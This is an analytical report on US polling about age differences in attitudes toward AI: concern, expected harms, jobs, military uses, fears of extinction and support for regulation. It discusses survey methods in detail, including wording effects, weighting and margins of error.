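# Age differences in public attitudes toward AI risk and the regulation of emerging technology

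## What is in dispute, and what do polls about AI measure?

Polling organisations have asked Americans about artificial intelligence (AI) every year since 2021. They ask whether AI excites or worries people, whether it will harm them or their country, whether it could end humanity, and whether government should do more to control it. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), from the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, reported that 52% of U.S. adults feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Younger and older adults often answer such questions differently, but the size of the difference, and even which group worries more, depends on the question, the year and the kind of survey.

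The difference bears on a debate about elections. Some reformers want to give younger people's votes more weight than older people's, because the young will live longer with the results. *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?* argues on philosophical grounds that if being affected by a decision entitles a person to a say in it, being affected more should entitle them to a larger say. But young people are also reputed to be the keenest on new technology. If they are, giving them more voting power might loosen the rules on AI, including rules against dangers that would arrive within their lifetimes.

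### Three expectations

Some evidence supports the worry that young people who are enthusiastic about AI will oppose safeguards. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of adults under 30 use AI chatbots (programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions in ordinary language), compared with 23% of those 65 and older. In 2021, adults under 30 were also the age group most likely to feel more excited than concerned about AI. Unlike people who have never used a tool, those who benefit from it every day can see what they would lose if it were restricted. But this worry is justified only if people who use AI also like it, and if liking it leads them to oppose safeguards. Students and office workers may use a chatbot because everyone around them does, and people who like a technology can still support rules for it, as many keen drivers support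 speed limits.

The opposite expectation is that self-interest should make young people more cautious, because they have more years ahead of them. Someone who is 20 in 2026 will be 64 in 2070, while someone who is 75 in 2026 will almost certainly be dead. If AI does lasting damage in the middle of the century, the younger person will bear it. But young people would also have more decades to enjoy any benefits, so they have more to gain as well as more to lose. People also don't vote only for themselves, and an old person with little to gain or lose may think mainly of grandchildren.

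Or age may hardly matter because opinion depends on something else, most obviously politics. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey report from the University of Pennsylvania, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought in June and July 2026 that government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 74% of adults aged 18–29 and 70% of those 65 and older. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about extinction. That political divide is recent, since the shares were 42% and 45% in 2023, and an age divide could open up in the same way.

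These expectations imply different age gaps. The age gap here means the figure for the youngest group in a survey minus the figure for the oldest, in percentage points. On a question about caution, the gap should be negative if young people are carefree enthusiasts, positive if their longer future makes them careful, and close to zero if age hardly matters. However, pollsters measure at least half a dozen attitudes that could be taken for caution, and commentators switch between them without distinguishing them.

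### What the questions measure

Polls differ in whether they measure excitement and concern about AI together or separately. Pew Research Center regularly asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (*American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). In 2021 the question also included a short explanation of AI programs, so the first result in the series is not exactly comparable with later ones. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked "How excited are you about AI" and "How concerned are you about AI" as separate questions (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It found that 35% were very or somewhat excited and 80% were very or somewhat concerned. These shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of Americans must be both.

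The question format also affects how many people report concern. That spring, YouGov (2026) let people choose as many feelings as they liked, and 47% chose "concerned". The share of Americans counted as concerned in 2026 was therefore 47%, 52% or 80%, depending on whether people chose from a list, weighed concern against excitement, or rated concern by itself. Comparing young people in one poll with older people in another is meaningless unless the questions match. Many people are also both hopeful and worried. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45% agreed that AI in science and technology will make life better for the average person and 35% agreed that it will make life worse, yet 70% expected harmful unintended outcomes.

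Expected harm is a forecast, unlike concern, which is a feeling. Gottfried and colleagues asked whether AI's impact over the next 20 years would be positive or negative, both for society and for the respondent personally. Of all adults, 40% expected a negative impact on society and 31% expected one on themselves. YouGov (2025) asked about both kinds of impact with no time limit, and Annenberg asks about the impact on the country over the next ten years. The time limit matters when comparing age groups because an 80-year-old who is asked about personal effects over 20 years will probably not live to the end of that period.

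Polls also ask about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or harm on a comparable scale. In April 2023 YouGov asked how concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". A commenter in *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the question is ambiguous. Two people who both think extinction would be terrible but unlikely could give different answers, one based on how bad it would be and the other on how likely it is. YouGov partly addressed this problem by asking separately how likely AI was to end humanity. 44% called it at least somewhat likely and 46% were at least somewhat concerned, but these may not be the same people.

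Answers on this subject also change with the wording of the question. In the same YouGov poll, 43% were concerned about human extinction from any cause, but 66% were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons, which is only one of the causes, because naming a threat makes it vivid. The choice of verb matters too. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked in September about future AI that "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were concerned. Part of the rise since 2023 may be real, but part may come from the wording, since "could threaten" is a far weaker claim than "will cause the end".

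Support for regulation is a view about what government should do. Annenberg asks whether government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. People can answer "too little" because of fake videos, privacy or electricity bills rather than anything in the distant future. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 72% of Americans who opposed an AI data centre in their community gave electricity costs as a reason. The argument over young voters is about long-horizon caution, a narrower attitude: willingness to slow or restrict a technology now because of harms that may come decades or more ahead. Quinnipiac came closer to measuring this in September, when it asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 86% were in favour. However, the question did not specify when the harms might occur.

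The last thing polls measure is salience, or how much an issue counts with a person when voting. They usually ask which issue matters most. In the November 2026 midterm elections, about four in ten voters named the economy and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). A belief can be common among voters even when almost none of those who hold it treat the issue as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of registered voters thought AI likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. 25% of registered voters held that belief but left AI out of their top two. When a group gains votes, policy on an issue changes only to the extent that its members vote on that issue or politicians expect them to.

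### How to read a breakdown by age

Most of these figures come from either probability-based surveys or opt-in panels. A probability-based survey picks its respondents at random from addresses, telephone numbers or a voter file. Pew Research Center (2026) has recruited its panel by address since 2018, and Quinnipiac's interviewers call random telephone numbers. The people who respond may still not be a random sample, because many of those selected refuse or drop out. The cumulative response rate for Pew's June 2026 survey, which counts losses at every stage, was 3%. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take online surveys, usually for rewards. YouGov draws a random target sample from a large government survey and then finds panellists who match it on traits such as age, race and education. Matching adjusts only for traits YouGov knows about, so it doesn't correct for whatever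 else leads a person to join a panel, or for bogus respondents, who click through without trying to be truthful. Comparisons by age raise another concern, because a 75-year-old who joins an online panel is probably more at ease with computers than most people of that age.

Both kinds of pollster then weight their data, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample resembles the population. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, the respondent with the largest weight counted about 120 times as much as the one with the smallest. Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, and the design effect is the factor by which they increase its variance. When the weights average one, a common approximation of the design effect is one plus the variance of the weights. YouGov's weights had a standard deviation of 0.891, so the design effect was about 1 + 0.79 = 1.79, and the 1,122 respondents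 gave about as much information as 625 equally weighted ones.

The loss of precision matters most within age groups, which are small to begin with. Annenberg interviewed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, with a design effect of 1.67 and a margin of error of ±3.48 points for the full sample. Only 213 of them were aged 18–29. Dividing 213 by the design effect gives an effective sample size of about 128. The 95% margin of error for a share near one half is then 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 128), or about ±9 points. The same calculation for the 289 respondents aged 65 and older gives a little over ±7 points. The margin of error for the difference between the two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, or about ±11 points.

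An age gap in that survey therefore has to exceed roughly 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gap on regulation was +4 points in the summer (74% against 70%) and −3 in the previous wave, in February and March, when most of the respondents were the same people. Neither figure shows that the young want more or less regulation than the old. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap in expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country, which was +21 in the earlier wave and +17 in the summer. The 11-point threshold assumes that the design effect is the same in every age group, which is only roughly true. It also accounts only for sampling error, and not for problems such as badly worded questions, which a larger sample would not fix.

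Pollsters also use different age brackets. Pew and Annenberg report ages 18–29, 30–49, 50–64 and 65 and older. YouGov divides the two middle groups at 45 instead of 50, and other pollsters put everyone under 35 in one group. Quinnipiac uses named generations, from Generation Z (born 1997–2008) to the Silent Generation (born 1928–1945), whose youngest members turn 81 in 2026. In March, 78% of Generation Z told Quinnipiac that government is not doing enough to regulate AI, compared with 74% of baby boomers (born 1946–1964) and 55% of the Silent Generation. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups is therefore 23 points, but it would have been 4 points if baby boomers had been the oldest group polled.

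The 23-point gap comes from differences in the don't-know rate, the share of a group that gives no opinion, which was 8% in Generation Z and 36% in the Silent Generation. Among those who did give an opinion, 86% of each generation wanted more from government. Leaving out the undecided could mislead, though, because nobody knows how they would split if pressed. Pollsters also differ in how they handle undecided people. Eileen Yam, a researcher at Pew, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that Pew often offers "not sure" as an answer on AI and that about a fifth of people choose it on some questions. Pew's question on excitement and concern has no such option, so some unsure people probably choose "equally both".

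An age gap can have three sources: age itself, if people grow more or less cautious as they get older; birth cohort, if people who grew up with smartphones keep the outlook they formed then; and the date of the survey, if an event such as a bad year for graduate jobs affects one age group more than the others. A single survey cannot separate them, because age is the year of the survey minus the year of birth. Repeated surveys help a little. Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, recorded rising concern about AI in every age group between 2020 and 2026, which suggests that events affected all of them. But about five of the twelve birth years in Pew's under-30 group changed between 2021 and 2026, so some of the change in that group's views may come from new members rather than from people changing their minds.

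## Are younger adults more worried about AI than older adults, and about what?

In 2021, older Americans were clearly more worried about AI than younger ones. By the summer of 2026, adults under 30 were almost as worried overall as older adults, and they were the most pessimistic age group about most specific harms, such as job losses and environmental damage.

### How concern has changed since 2021

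The best evidence on how the age gap has moved is the Pew series that McClain and Park broke down by age. These are the percentages in each group who were more concerned than excited:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Age gap (18–29 minus 65+) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | −12 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | −16 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | −19 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | −20 |
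| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | −9 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | −4 |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT was becoming widely known, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in all four age groups. By 2026, it had risen another 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen 2 points among those 65 and older. The gap narrowed almost entirely because young people became more worried. McClain and Park describe the two groups as on a par in 2026, which is fair, since a 4-point difference between subgroups of one survey could easily be due to chance.

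In 2024 the data led to a very different conclusion and fitted the picture of young people as carefree enthusiasts reasonably well. The gap in concern had widened for three surveys running, and adults under 30 were 20 points less concerned than the oldest group. Among adults under 30, 19% were more excited than concerned, compared with 4% of the oldest group. By 2026 the excited share among adults under 30 had fallen to 11%, less than half the 25% of 2021. They are still 7 points more likely than the oldest group to be mainly excited, but few people of any age are.

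Concern among people aged 50–64 fell from 59% in 2023 to 56%, 52% and then 47% in 2026, taking them from nearly the most worried age group to the least. Most of the movement was into the middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", while the share who were more excited than concerned barely changed, from 7% in 2023 to 8% in 2026. Experience with chatbots does not seem to explain the fall on its own. Gottfried and colleagues found that use in this age group rose from 25% to 42% between 2024 and 2026, but use also rose in every other age group without any such fall in concern. Concern no longer rises steadily with age, as it did up to 2025. It is now highest among the youngest and oldest adults, so comparing only those two groups would miss the lower concern in between.

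### Changed minds or new members?

About five twelfths of Pew's under-30 group in 2026, those aged 18–22, were too young to take part in 2021. Concern in the group may have risen only because the teenagers who have since joined it were more worried.

To test this, suppose that the other seven twelfths, who were 18–24 in 2021, still answer as the whole under-30 group did then, with 31% more concerned than excited. If x is the percentage among the newcomers, then

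(7/12 × 31) + (5/12 × x) = 55,

which gives x ≈ 89. Nearly nine in ten newcomers would have to be more concerned than excited. The highest figure for any age group in any year of the series is 61%.

The change since 2024 is even harder to explain by replacement. Concern rose from 39% to 55%, but only about two of the group's twelve birth years turned over in that time. If concern among everyone else had stayed the same, the share of newcomers who were concerned would have to be (55 − 10/12 × 39) × 6 = 135%, which is impossible. Even if sampling error had exaggerated the rise, and the true figures were 43% in 2024 and 51% in 2026, about 91% of newcomers would need to be concerned, which is possible but not believable. More likely, newcomers answer much like the rest of the group, in which case concern rose by the full 16 points among people who were already adults in 2024.

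So most of the rise must come from people changing their minds, as must most of the fall among people aged 50–64. About three of that group's fifteen birth years changed between 2023 and 2026. If the other twelve had stayed at 59%, the group's overall figure would be 47% only if none of the newcomers were more concerned than excited.

Opinions that moved 16 points in two years could move again, in either direction. They may therefore be a less reliable guide to how young voters would treat AI over the coming decades than lasting generational opinions would be.

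### Expected harm

Younger adults are more likely than older adults to predict that AI will have negative effects, although the age gap is reversed when pollsters ask how people feel about AI. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 adults and found that 48% of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of those aged 30–49, 38% of those aged 50–64 and 35% of those 65 and older. The youngest group was therefore 13 points more likely than the oldest to expect a negative effect on society. It was also 9 points more likely to expect a negative effect on themselves (37% versus 28%).

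Older adults were about as likely as younger adults to expect AI to have a positive effect on society (15% of those 65 and older, 14% of those under 30). But more of them were unsure. 21% gave no forecast for society, compared with 8% of younger adults, and that 13-point difference is as large as the gap in pessimism. Among those who gave a forecast, 52% of younger adults and 44% of older adults expected harm to society. On the personal question, 29% of older adults were unsure, and among those who gave a forecast, the shares expecting harm were only 3 points apart (42% of younger adults, 39% of older adults). The personal gap may therefore exist mostly because people in their seventies and eighties are reluctant to say how AI will affect them over 20 years.

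The gaps were wider when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's impact on the country over ten years. In February and March 2026, 53% of adults aged 18–29 expected a negative impact, compared with 32% of those 65 and older. In June and July, the figures were 47% and 30%. Leaving out the unsure barely changes the summer gap, because only 12% of the oldest group were unsure. On this question, older people were more hopeful, with 21% expecting a positive impact, compared with 11% of the young. Young adults were also more likely to expect a "very negative" impact (30%, compared with 14% of the oldest group). Most respondents took part in both surveys, so the summer one mainly shows that the gap was still there four months later.

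The Quinnipiac University Poll seems to contradict all this. In March 2026 its interviewers found nearly the same level of concern across generations:

| | Generation Z | Millennials | Generation X | Baby boomers | Silent Generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Born | 1997–2008 | 1981–1996 | 1965–1980 | 1946–1964 | 1928–1945 |
| Very or somewhat concerned (%) | 78 | 81 | 79 | 82 | 72 |
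| Very concerned (%) | 35 | 39 | 36 | 39 | 31 |
| More harm than good in daily life (%) | 55 | 52 | 57 | 58 | 48 |
| More good than harm in daily life (%) | 36 | 40 | 33 | 33 | 22 |

The share of people who were very concerned was also nearly the same across generations. That share was far below 100%, so it had room to show differences that the 80% figure for overall concern might have hidden. Generation Z, which covers roughly the same people as Pew's under-30 group, was 4 points less concerned than the baby boomers, very close to what Pew found in June.

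Quinnipiac's question about harm is harder to square with Annenberg's. It showed no clear pattern by age, and among people who picked a side, 60% of Generation Z expected more harm than good, compared with 64% of baby boomers and 69% of the Silent Generation. The likely reason is that Quinnipiac asked about people's "day-to-day lives" and Annenberg about the United States. Pew asked about both society and the self, and the age gap was larger for society. Young people are more pessimistic than their elders about what AI will do to the country, but much less distinctive in what they expect for themselves. (YouGov's results on personal impact point the other way from Pew's, for reasons that have to do with how it finds its respondents.)

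People's forecasts about AI also differ more by age than by party. In Annenberg's summer survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, a gap of 5 points, while the gap between the youngest and oldest adults was 17 points. Party mattered far more than age on whether government has done too little to regulate AI. People's expectations about AI therefore seem to depend more on age than their views on regulation do, so one is a poor guide to the other.

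### Anger among Generation Z

Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* (2026) covers young people's feelings about AI, which these other surveys reveal little about. In February and March 2026, Gallup asked 1,572 people aged 14–29 from its probability-based panel whether they agreed that AI made them feel each of several emotions, four of which were also in its 2025 survey. From 2025 to 2026, the share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22% and the share who felt hopeful fell from 27% to 18%. The share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%, and the share who felt anxious stayed at 42%.

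Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, so someone who becomes less excited can move from "equally" to "more concerned" without becoming more afraid. Since anxiety among the young has held steady, lost enthusiasm and rising anger may account for much of the 8-point rise in Pew's figure for them between 2025 and 2026.

Much of the concern among Gallup's respondents was about their own abilities. Forty-two percent expected AI to hurt their ability to think carefully about information, while 25% expected it to help. For coming up with new ideas, the figures were 38% and 31%. Eight in ten also thought AI was likely to make learning harder in future, but that result deserves less weight because the question was about AI "designed to mainly complete tasks faster" (full report, Gallup, *The AI Paradox*, 2026). That wording could lead respondents to think something else is being sacrificed.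 Younger respondents were much less inclined than older ones to say AI was very likely to make learning harder, which is another reason to doubt that people who recently turned 18 are behind the rise in Pew's figures.

Gallup did not ask older adults these questions in the same survey, so the survey does not show whether older adults have become angrier too. Its sample also includes people too young to vote. Still, the change between the two years is large, and it is consistent with what Pew found when it asked adults under 30 a different question.

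Zach Hrynowski, a researcher at Gallup, suggested in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) that Generation Z's anger about AI may come from worsening prospects for entry-level workers. Among employed members of Generation Z, the share who thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed its benefits rose from 37% to 48% in a year, while the share who thought the opposite fell from 20% to 15%. These changes fit his suggestion, but they would also fit Generation Z becoming more negative about AI in general.

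### Jobs

In 2024, adults under 30 were less likely than middle-aged adults to expect AI to reduce jobs, but by 2026 they were equally likely to. In Pew's 2024 survey, 61% of those under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 66% of those aged 30–49, 69% of those aged 50–64 and 58% of those 65 and older. McClain and Park report that by June 2026 the share had risen to 73% among those under 30, level with the two middle groups, and to 63% among those 65 and older. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups grew from 3 to 10 percentage points.

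Quinnipiac found larger age differences in March 2026, when 81% of Generation Z expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 71% of millennials, 67% of Generation X, 66% of baby boomers and 57% of the Silent Generation. Almost everyone in Generation Z and among the baby boomers gave an opinion, so older people being unsure cannot explain the 15-point difference between them. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% of adults under 30 expected a negative impact on employment over ten years, compared with 50% of those 65 and older.

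CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a contrary result from a YouGov survey of 2,064 adults in May. Most people, young and old, expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but younger people "relatively less so". CBS News suggests that young people worry less because they know AI better. Quinnipiac's poll is evidence against that explanation, because 64% of Generation Z said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, twice the share of baby boomers, yet they were the most pessimistic generation about jobs. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said that fluency with AI and optimism were moving in opposite directions.

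The respondents themselves may differ. CBS News used YouGov's opt-in panel, and other YouGov polls have found young people unusually hopeful about AI's economic effects. In one from the same month, 45% of adults under 30 thought AI was likely to bring economic gains for everyone, compared with less than a third of those 45 and older (YouGov, 2026). Three probability-based surveys, which are a better guide than the opt-in polls, found young people more pessimistic about jobs than the oldest adults.

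However, young workers do not seem to be the most worried about their current jobs. Among employed people in Quinnipiac's poll, 26% of Generation Z were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, compared with 34% of millennials, 25% of Generation X and 35% of baby boomers. Only 800 respondents were employed, so these differences could be due to chance. Annenberg asked in the winter how worried people were about losing their job or having their hours cut. Excluding those not working, about 33% of adults under 30 were worried, compared with 48% of those aged 30–49, 40% of those aged 50–64 and 31% of those 65 and older. Worry peaked in early middle age, when many people have mortgages and children. Again, young adults stand out in how they judge the country's prospects, but not their own.

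A 20-year-old may worry about never getting a good first job, but neither pollster asked about that. Graduates have some grounds for this worry. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that hiring of younger white-collar workers has slowed and puts unemployment among college graduates under 29 at 3.7% since 2022, up from 3.1% before the COVID-19 pandemic. It also cites an Axios–Generation Lab poll in which 27% of people aged 18–34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because of AI. Such losses are much rarer than people think, according to research Axios describes, and some reporting attributes the slow hiring to remote work and employers' reluctance to train beginners. But young people's beliefs about the job market matter more for explaining their opinions than whether AI is to blame for the slowdown.

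Worry about jobs could make young voters favour restrictions on AI, but it is a poor indicator of concern about long-term risks. People who want AI slowed to protect entry-level work would support some of the same laws today as people who want to avoid a disaster in 2060, but only the first group would have a reason to change their minds if graduate hiring recovered.

### Environment, information and other harms

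Annenberg asked about the impact of AI over the next ten years in 13 areas, seven of them in the winter survey and six in the summer. The percentages expecting a negative impact were as follows:

| Area | 18–29 | 65+ | Age gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environment | 67 | 35 | +32 |
| Household utility costs | 53 | 25 | +28 |
| Education and skills | 51 | 29 | +22 |
| Creative arts | 53 | 32 | +21 |
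| Accuracy of news and information online | 63 | 43 | +20 |
| Employment and jobs | 69 | 50 | +19 |
| The economy | 45 | 29 | +16 |
| Medical research | 25 | 9 | +16 |
| Government services | 36 | 22 | +14 |
| Mental health | 53 | 41 | +12 |
| Children's safety online | 66 | 57 | +9 |
| U.S. competition with China | 45 | 36 | +9 |
| Privacy and data security | 72 | 64 | +8 |

The youngest adults were more negative than the oldest in all 13 areas. These results aren't independent, because the same two hundred or so young people answered most of the questions. If Annenberg's panel happened to include unusually gloomy young people, every row would be affected. But the gaps range from 8 to 32 points, so a general tendency of young people to answer negatively can't be the only cause. The gaps on privacy, children's safety and China are too small to rule out chance, which requires a difference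 of about 11 points in this survey.

The age gap is widest on the environment. Among adults under 30, 49% expected a very negative impact, compared with 16% of those 65 and older. Some of the difference arises because 23% of the older group said they didn't know, compared with 5% of the younger group. Leaving out the unsure gives about 71% and 45%, still a large gap. The middle groups fall in between, at 53% and 41%, so pessimism declines steadily with age. Many respondents were probably thinking of data centres' use of electricity and water. That would also explain the wide gap on utility costs, and young adults are the most opposed to having a data centre built nearby. Alternatively, young adults may be more worried about the environment in general, and AI has become one more reason. Annenberg's questions can't separate the two explanations. Party does not obviously account for the age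 gap, since Democrats (58%) and Republicans (37%) differed less than the young and the old did.

The age groups came closest to agreeing about privacy, where the share expecting AI to have a negative impact ranged only from 64% to 72%. But the youngest adults were more likely than the oldest to choose "very negative" (55% versus 36%).

Young adults were again more pessimistic about the world than about themselves. Among adults under 30, 63% expected AI to damage the accuracy of online information, but 76% of Generation Z told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat confident they could tell a genuine video from an AI-generated fake, compared with 35% of baby boomers. That confidence may be misplaced, since 38% of Generation Z said they had shared a video they later found out was AI-generated, compared with 18% of baby boomers. But young people may come across more such videos, or be quicker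 to discover their mistakes.

Creativity differs from the other concerns because some young adults say chatbots hurt their own. Gottfried and colleagues asked whether using chatbots helps or hurts people's creativity. Of adults under 30, 25% said it helps and 20% said it hurts. Among those 65 and older, the figures were 10% and 2%, but 77% of them don't use chatbots. Among users only, about 30% of the younger group and 9% of the older group said chatbots hurt their creativity, though the older users are a small and probably unusual group. The worry about creativity extends beyond young adults. In a June 2025 survey of all adults, Pew Research Center (2025) found that far more people expected AI to erode than to improve both creative thinking and the ability to form meaningful relationships.

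Older people are most hopeful about AI in medical research. In the winter, 63% of both those aged 50–64 and those 65 and older told Annenberg they expected a positive impact, compared with 55% at ages 30–49 and 43% of adults under 30. It was the only one of the 13 areas in which more young people expected good than harm. Older people have more to gain from new treatments soon, which may be why they think of medicine more readily when asked about AI. Their optimism does not clearly extend from research to treatment. When Quinnipiac asked about health care, 48% of baby boomers expected more good than harm, as did 48% of millennials, 44% of Generation Z and 37% of Generation X.

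Young people may be pessimistic about AI in so many areas because they distrust technology companies. Stewart and Tanner (2026), of the Brookings Institution, see the backlash as the continuation of a decade in which young people lost trust in technology and social media firms. This would explain why the young are more negative even about medical research, but it explains the timing less well. In Pew's series, adults under 30 were still the most excited age group in 2024, when most of that decade had passed. A long decline in trust may have made young people readier to turn against AI, but something more recent must have set off the backlash, most plausibly the job market.

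### Military uses

Quinnipiac also asked in March about two military uses of AI, and younger generations were much more opposed to both than older ones. Using AI to select targets was opposed by 69% of Generation Z, 60% of millennials, 47% of Generation X, 40% of baby boomers and 32% of the Silent Generation. Opposition to using AI in surveillance for security purposes fell from 58% in Generation Z to 36% among baby boomers and 29% in the Silent Generation. The oldest respondents were again the least likely to have an opinion, but this explains only a small part of the difference on targeting. Among those who took a side, 74% of Generation Z and 41% of the Silent Generation were opposed.

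These answers come closer than most to measuring caution, because respondents judged whether an institution should use AI for a particular purpose and didn't just predict harm. They are also more political. On using AI to select targets, 72% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans were opposed, a wider gap than the one between generations. Quinnipiac also did not ask about the same activities without AI. A young person who dislikes surveillance or distrusts the military would have answered "oppose" whatever the technology, so an unknown part of the generational gap has nothing to do with AI.

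## Which age groups fear that AI could end humanity?

In April 2023, Americans under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and older to tell YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. When YouGov asked again three years later, it found almost no difference between the two groups. Both polls used YouGov's opt-in panel, and no probability-based survey has yet confirmed the 2023 gap.

### The polls of April 2023

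YouGov asked about AI and extinction twice that month. The first poll asked 20,810 adults about extinction after asking how likely they thought AI was to overtake human intelligence and whether they supported a six-month pause in some AI development. The pause question quoted an open letter in which technology leaders cited "profound risks to society and humanity". Someone who has just read that warning may be more willing to report fear. YouGov redesigned the poll after comments on social media and in the press.

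The second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, left out the question about AI's intelligence and moved the question about the pause to after the extinction questions. YouGov first asked how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 and a million years, and how concerned people were about that, whatever the cause. It then asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes. The 10% who thought AI could not possibly end humanity skipped the question about concern, so nobody had to accept the premise to answer.

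In both polls, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In the second, the share was 60% among adults under 30 and 30% among those 65 and older, a gap of 30 percentage points. The first poll had also found less concern among older people. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, and the leading questions in the first poll can't be the cause, since the pattern also appeared in the second poll, which didn't use them. But both samples came from the same panel, so if the young people who join it are unusual, both polls would be wrong in the same direction.

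General concern about AI showed the opposite pattern, with older people more concerned than younger people. Pew Research Center (2026) recorded an age gap of −19 for the same year. The two results are compatible, because a young person who liked ChatGPT but thought AI might one day kill everyone could have told Pew "more excited" and YouGov "very concerned". A group's general concern about AI is therefore a poor guide to how much it fears extinction.

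### Fear of AI or general pessimism?

The age gap was no larger for AI than for other threats, which suggests that young people had not reached a judgement specific to AI. The table shows the share of all adults in the second poll who were at least somewhat concerned about each cause of extinction, and how the youngest and oldest groups compared.

| Possible cause of extinction | Concerned, all adults (%) | Age gap (under 30 minus 65+) |
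| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | 66 | none |
| World war | 66 | none |
| Pandemic | 53 | not given |
| Climate change | 52 | about as large as for AI |
| AI | 46 | +30 |
| Act of God | 42 | about as large as for AI |
| Asteroid impact | 37 | about as large as for AI |
| Worldwide inability to have children | 31 | about as large as for AI |
| Alien invasion | 25 | about as large as for AI |

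Young people have no more reason than older people to fear asteroids or aliens. They were also far more concerned about extinction before YouGov named any cause (62% against 29%). Concern about AI was within 2 points of concern about extinction in general among the young, and within 1 point among the old. The AI question seems to have measured much the same attitude as the general one.

Nuclear weapons and world war are the exceptions, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation, that young people are more afraid of everything. About two-thirds of both groups were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. Naming nuclear weapons raised concern from 29% to about 66% among older people, but by only about 4 points among young people. Older people were willing to say that extinction concerned them when they recognised the cause.

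That also counts against the idea that older people care less about extinction because they have fewer years left to lose. A 75-year-old would lose as many years to a nuclear war next spring as to a rogue AI. Perhaps older people reserve their concern for dangers they have seen the world come close to, and discount those they know from films. Or perhaps young people are more willing to say they are concerned about an exotic threat, because they are really uneasy, because they tend to agree with whatever a survey asks or, among bogus respondents, because they answer carelessly. One in ten respondents were concerned about all nine threats. Under either explanation, the 30-point gap is weak evidence that young people had thought harder about AI or judged it more dangerous than other threats.

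In YouGov's second poll, young and old disagreed more about how soon humanity will end than about whether it will. Among adults under 30, 30% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within the next decade, compared with 13% of those 65 and older, a gap of 17 points. The gap was smaller over longer periods. Anyone who expects humanity to end within ten years should also expect it to end within a thousand, so if people answered consistently, the gap narrowed because agreement rose more among older people as the period lengthened. Across all ages, 18% thought the end was likely within a decade and 51% within a millennium.

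Young people's extra pessimism was greatest about the next ten years, most of which many older respondents could also expect to live through. Self-interest would predict the largest gap over 50 or 100 years, since young people can expect to be alive in 2070. A difference in belief also can't explain all of the difference in concern, because the gap in general concern was about twice the gap in expecting extinction within a decade. The rest must come from how much the possibility of extinction troubles people, or how freely they say that it does.

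A later poll used a format in which nobody can worry about everything. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three causes that were most likely to bring about human extinction. These are the percentages choosing some of the answers:

| Cause | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65+ | Age gap (18–29 minus 65+) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | 61 | 54 | 50 | 56 | +5 |
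| Climate change | 49 | 40 | 25 | 26 | +23 |
| Robots or AI | 21 | 18 | 15 | 11 | +10 |
| Alien invasion | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Meteor or asteroid | 13 | 23 | 25 | 22 | −9 |
| A pandemic | 20 | 29 | 24 | 31 | −11 |

With only three choices, young people no longer stood out on aliens, and they were less likely than older people to choose an asteroid. They were still more likely to choose AI, and the share choosing it fell steadily with age. The 10-point gap is probably not chance, since its margin of error is about ±8 points after allowing for YouGov's unequal weights. This is the best evidence that young people single out AI, though the gap is a third the size of the one in 2023, and the generations differ much more on climate change.

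But the August question measures how people rank possible causes of extinction rather than how much they fear them. A person who thinks extinction is almost impossible can still choose three causes. Choosing one cause also leaves less room for others. Democrats chose climate change far more often than Republicans did (56% to 12%), which may be why fewer of them chose AI (12% to 18%). Young people also chose climate change often, which could have lowered their figure for AI in the same way.

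### How the gap closed

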